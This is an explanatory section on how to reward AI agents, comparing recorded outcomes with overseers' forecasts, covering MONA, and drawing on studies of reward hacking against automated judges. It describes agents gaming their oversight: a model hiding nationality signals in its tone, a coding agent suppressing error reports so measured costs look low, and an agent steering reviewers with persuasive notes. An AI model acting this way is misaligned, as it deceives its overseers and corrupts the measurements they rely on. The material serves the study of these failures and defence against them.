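An overseer could try to improve its forecasts by running the rest of the task to see the result. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with the loans. They had a fixed copy of the model make a decision from each summary, and used that decision's score as the approval for the summary. The trained model again learned to signal nationality through its tone, because the fixed copy used the tone to make more "correct" decisions.

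The hindsight simulation from the previous section can have the same weakness, because it rewards a model for any hidden strategy that works in the simulator. Farquhar and colleagues prefer forecasts made before the outcome. MONA can't prevent flattery and other single-step hacks, so they would use other methods for those.

Better forecasters can bring back the same problem. If the overseer asks a prediction market how well a loan summary will do, traders who notice the hidden signal will forecast a high score. The overseer then approves the summary without knowing why the forecast is high. The forecast accurately predicts the recorded score, but that score is not what the designers want.

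### A design choice that costs time months later

A coding agent that has to add a tax calculation to a company's software might have four options. It can copy existing code into several places, which is quick but makes every future change slower. It can build one shared module. It can copy the code and also suppress the error reports that the company uses to record maintenance time. Or it can use an unfamiliar design that happens to be excellent. All the figures below are invented, and work is measured in hours.

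| Design | Cost now | Real cost over six months | Recorded cost over six months | Reviewer's forecast | Reward from recorded outcome | Reward from forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied code | 4 | 30 | 30 | 25 | −34 | −29 |
| Shared module | 10 | 6 | 6 | 8 | −16 | −18 |
| Copied code, errors suppressed | 5 | 60 | 2 | 25 | −7 | −30 |
| Unfamiliar design | 8 | 1 | 1 | 20 | −9 | −28 |

A reward based only on today's cost would favour copying the code. The recorded outcome correctly ranks the shared module above the copied code, but it gives the highest reward to suppressing the errors, which actually costs the most. The reviewer's forecast gives the highest reward to the shared module. The reviewer hasn't noticed what suppressing the errors will do, but that change doesn't look useful, so it earns no extra approval.

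The forecast also misses the best design, which would have saved 7 hours compared with the shared module. A less experienced reviewer might expect the copied code to need only 10 hours of work later. The reward for copying would then rise to −14, and the agent would learn to copy. The agent could cause the same mistake by adding a persuasive note about how easy the copies will be to maintain. Farquhar and colleagues warn that letting an agent explain its action before the overseer decides makes this more likely.

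An agent rewarded according to recorded outcomes learns to exploit errors in how they are measured. A reward based on a reviewer's forecast depends instead on the reviewer's judgement, which can also be wrong. Outcome rewards also take six months to arrive, and they reflect everything other programmers did in that time as well as the design's effects. They are the better choice when the agent can't affect the outcome or how it is measured, as in forecasting the news. When the agent can affect either and a serious mistake would be hard to detect, a competent reviewer's forecast is the safer reward.

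### Mixing outcomes and forecasts

The simplest mixture lets rewards pass back over a limited number of steps and uses approval for everything after that. In the camera task, a longer horizon was safe when the agent needed more boxes to block the camera, because the hack then took more steps. A designer who doesn't know how many steps the shortest hack takes can't be sure which horizon is safe. A longer horizon also isn't always more effective, since a plan that looks best over two steps can turn out worse than one chosen for its first step alone.

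Other mixtures use final results to work out a reward for each step. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists several, including PRIME, which infers step rewards from outcomes, and HISR, which adjusts them with hindsight. These methods help with credit assignment, but they can't be used with MONA because they make the reward for a step depend on what the step led to.

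Some agents also need to know their rewards after deployment, when outcomes that were available in training may be missing. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, Vamplew and Foale (2026) give the example of an agent that tries to maximize the smaller of two totals. One action adds 4 to either total at random, and the agent can then add 4 to the other. If the agent can see which total rose, the smaller total always ends at 4. If it learned this plan but later gets only a forecast of 2 for each total, it guesses wrong half the time and averages 2. An agent trained on the forecasts would choose a safe alternative worth 3. So developers who know that outcomes will be missing after deployment should train the agent on forecasts.

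The company can also use late outcomes only to recalibrate the overseer, much as late laboratory results correct the estimator in a distillation column. It would store each reviewer's forecast, compare it with the recorded cost six months later, and use the differences to improve forecasts for new tasks. It would never use the recorded cost to reward the agent for the original choice, so the delay in measuring the outcome would not make the agent's rewards late or stale.

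In the coding example, reviewers would learn from this that the unfamiliar design leads to 1 hour of later work, not 20, and the next agent could learn to use it. But they would also learn that suppressing errors reduces the recorded later work to 2 hours, and their corrected forecasts would then reward the next agent for suppressing errors. Recalibration slows this error down but doesn't remove it. The delay gives the company time to ask why reviewers forecast 25 hours when only 2 were later recorded, which it should do before it changes how they forecast.

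No published experiment appears to have tested this arrangement with outcomes that were actually late. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It uses a limited number of true scores to correct an automated judge, then trains a model against the corrected judge. In tests on writing clinical notes and on sycophancy, collecting true scores for typical responses left the reward hacking in place, while collecting them for a sample chosen to expose the judge's mistakes reduced it.

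Typical responses are a poor test of the judge because its worst mistakes are rare before training. Suppose one response in a thousand is bad but the judge overrates it. A sample of 200 typical responses has an 82 per cent chance of containing none of these, so the judge would look accurate. If training against the judge then multiplies the odds of a bad response by 22,000, about 96 per cent of responses will be bad.

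Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore sample mainly from a model already trained against the uncorrected judge, with extra weight on its rarer responses. They prove that the final model falls short of the best possible one by at most

(β/2) × C × V

where β is the strength of the training and V is the variance of the judge's remaining error across the sample. C is the largest factor by which any model that training might produce could make a response more likely than it is in the sample. Their sampling method keeps C as small as possible. The proof assumes that the judge is within a known distance of the truth, which they admit developers usually can't check.

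Their true scores come from sources such as expert review, so L is short. A doctor can review a bad clinical note that nobody will use. But developers can learn the late outcome of bad advice only if someone follows it, and this method selects responses that are likely to be bad. They would have to limit such trials to cases where a mistake does little harm and can be reversed, which are not the cases where they most need to know whether the overseer is wrong.
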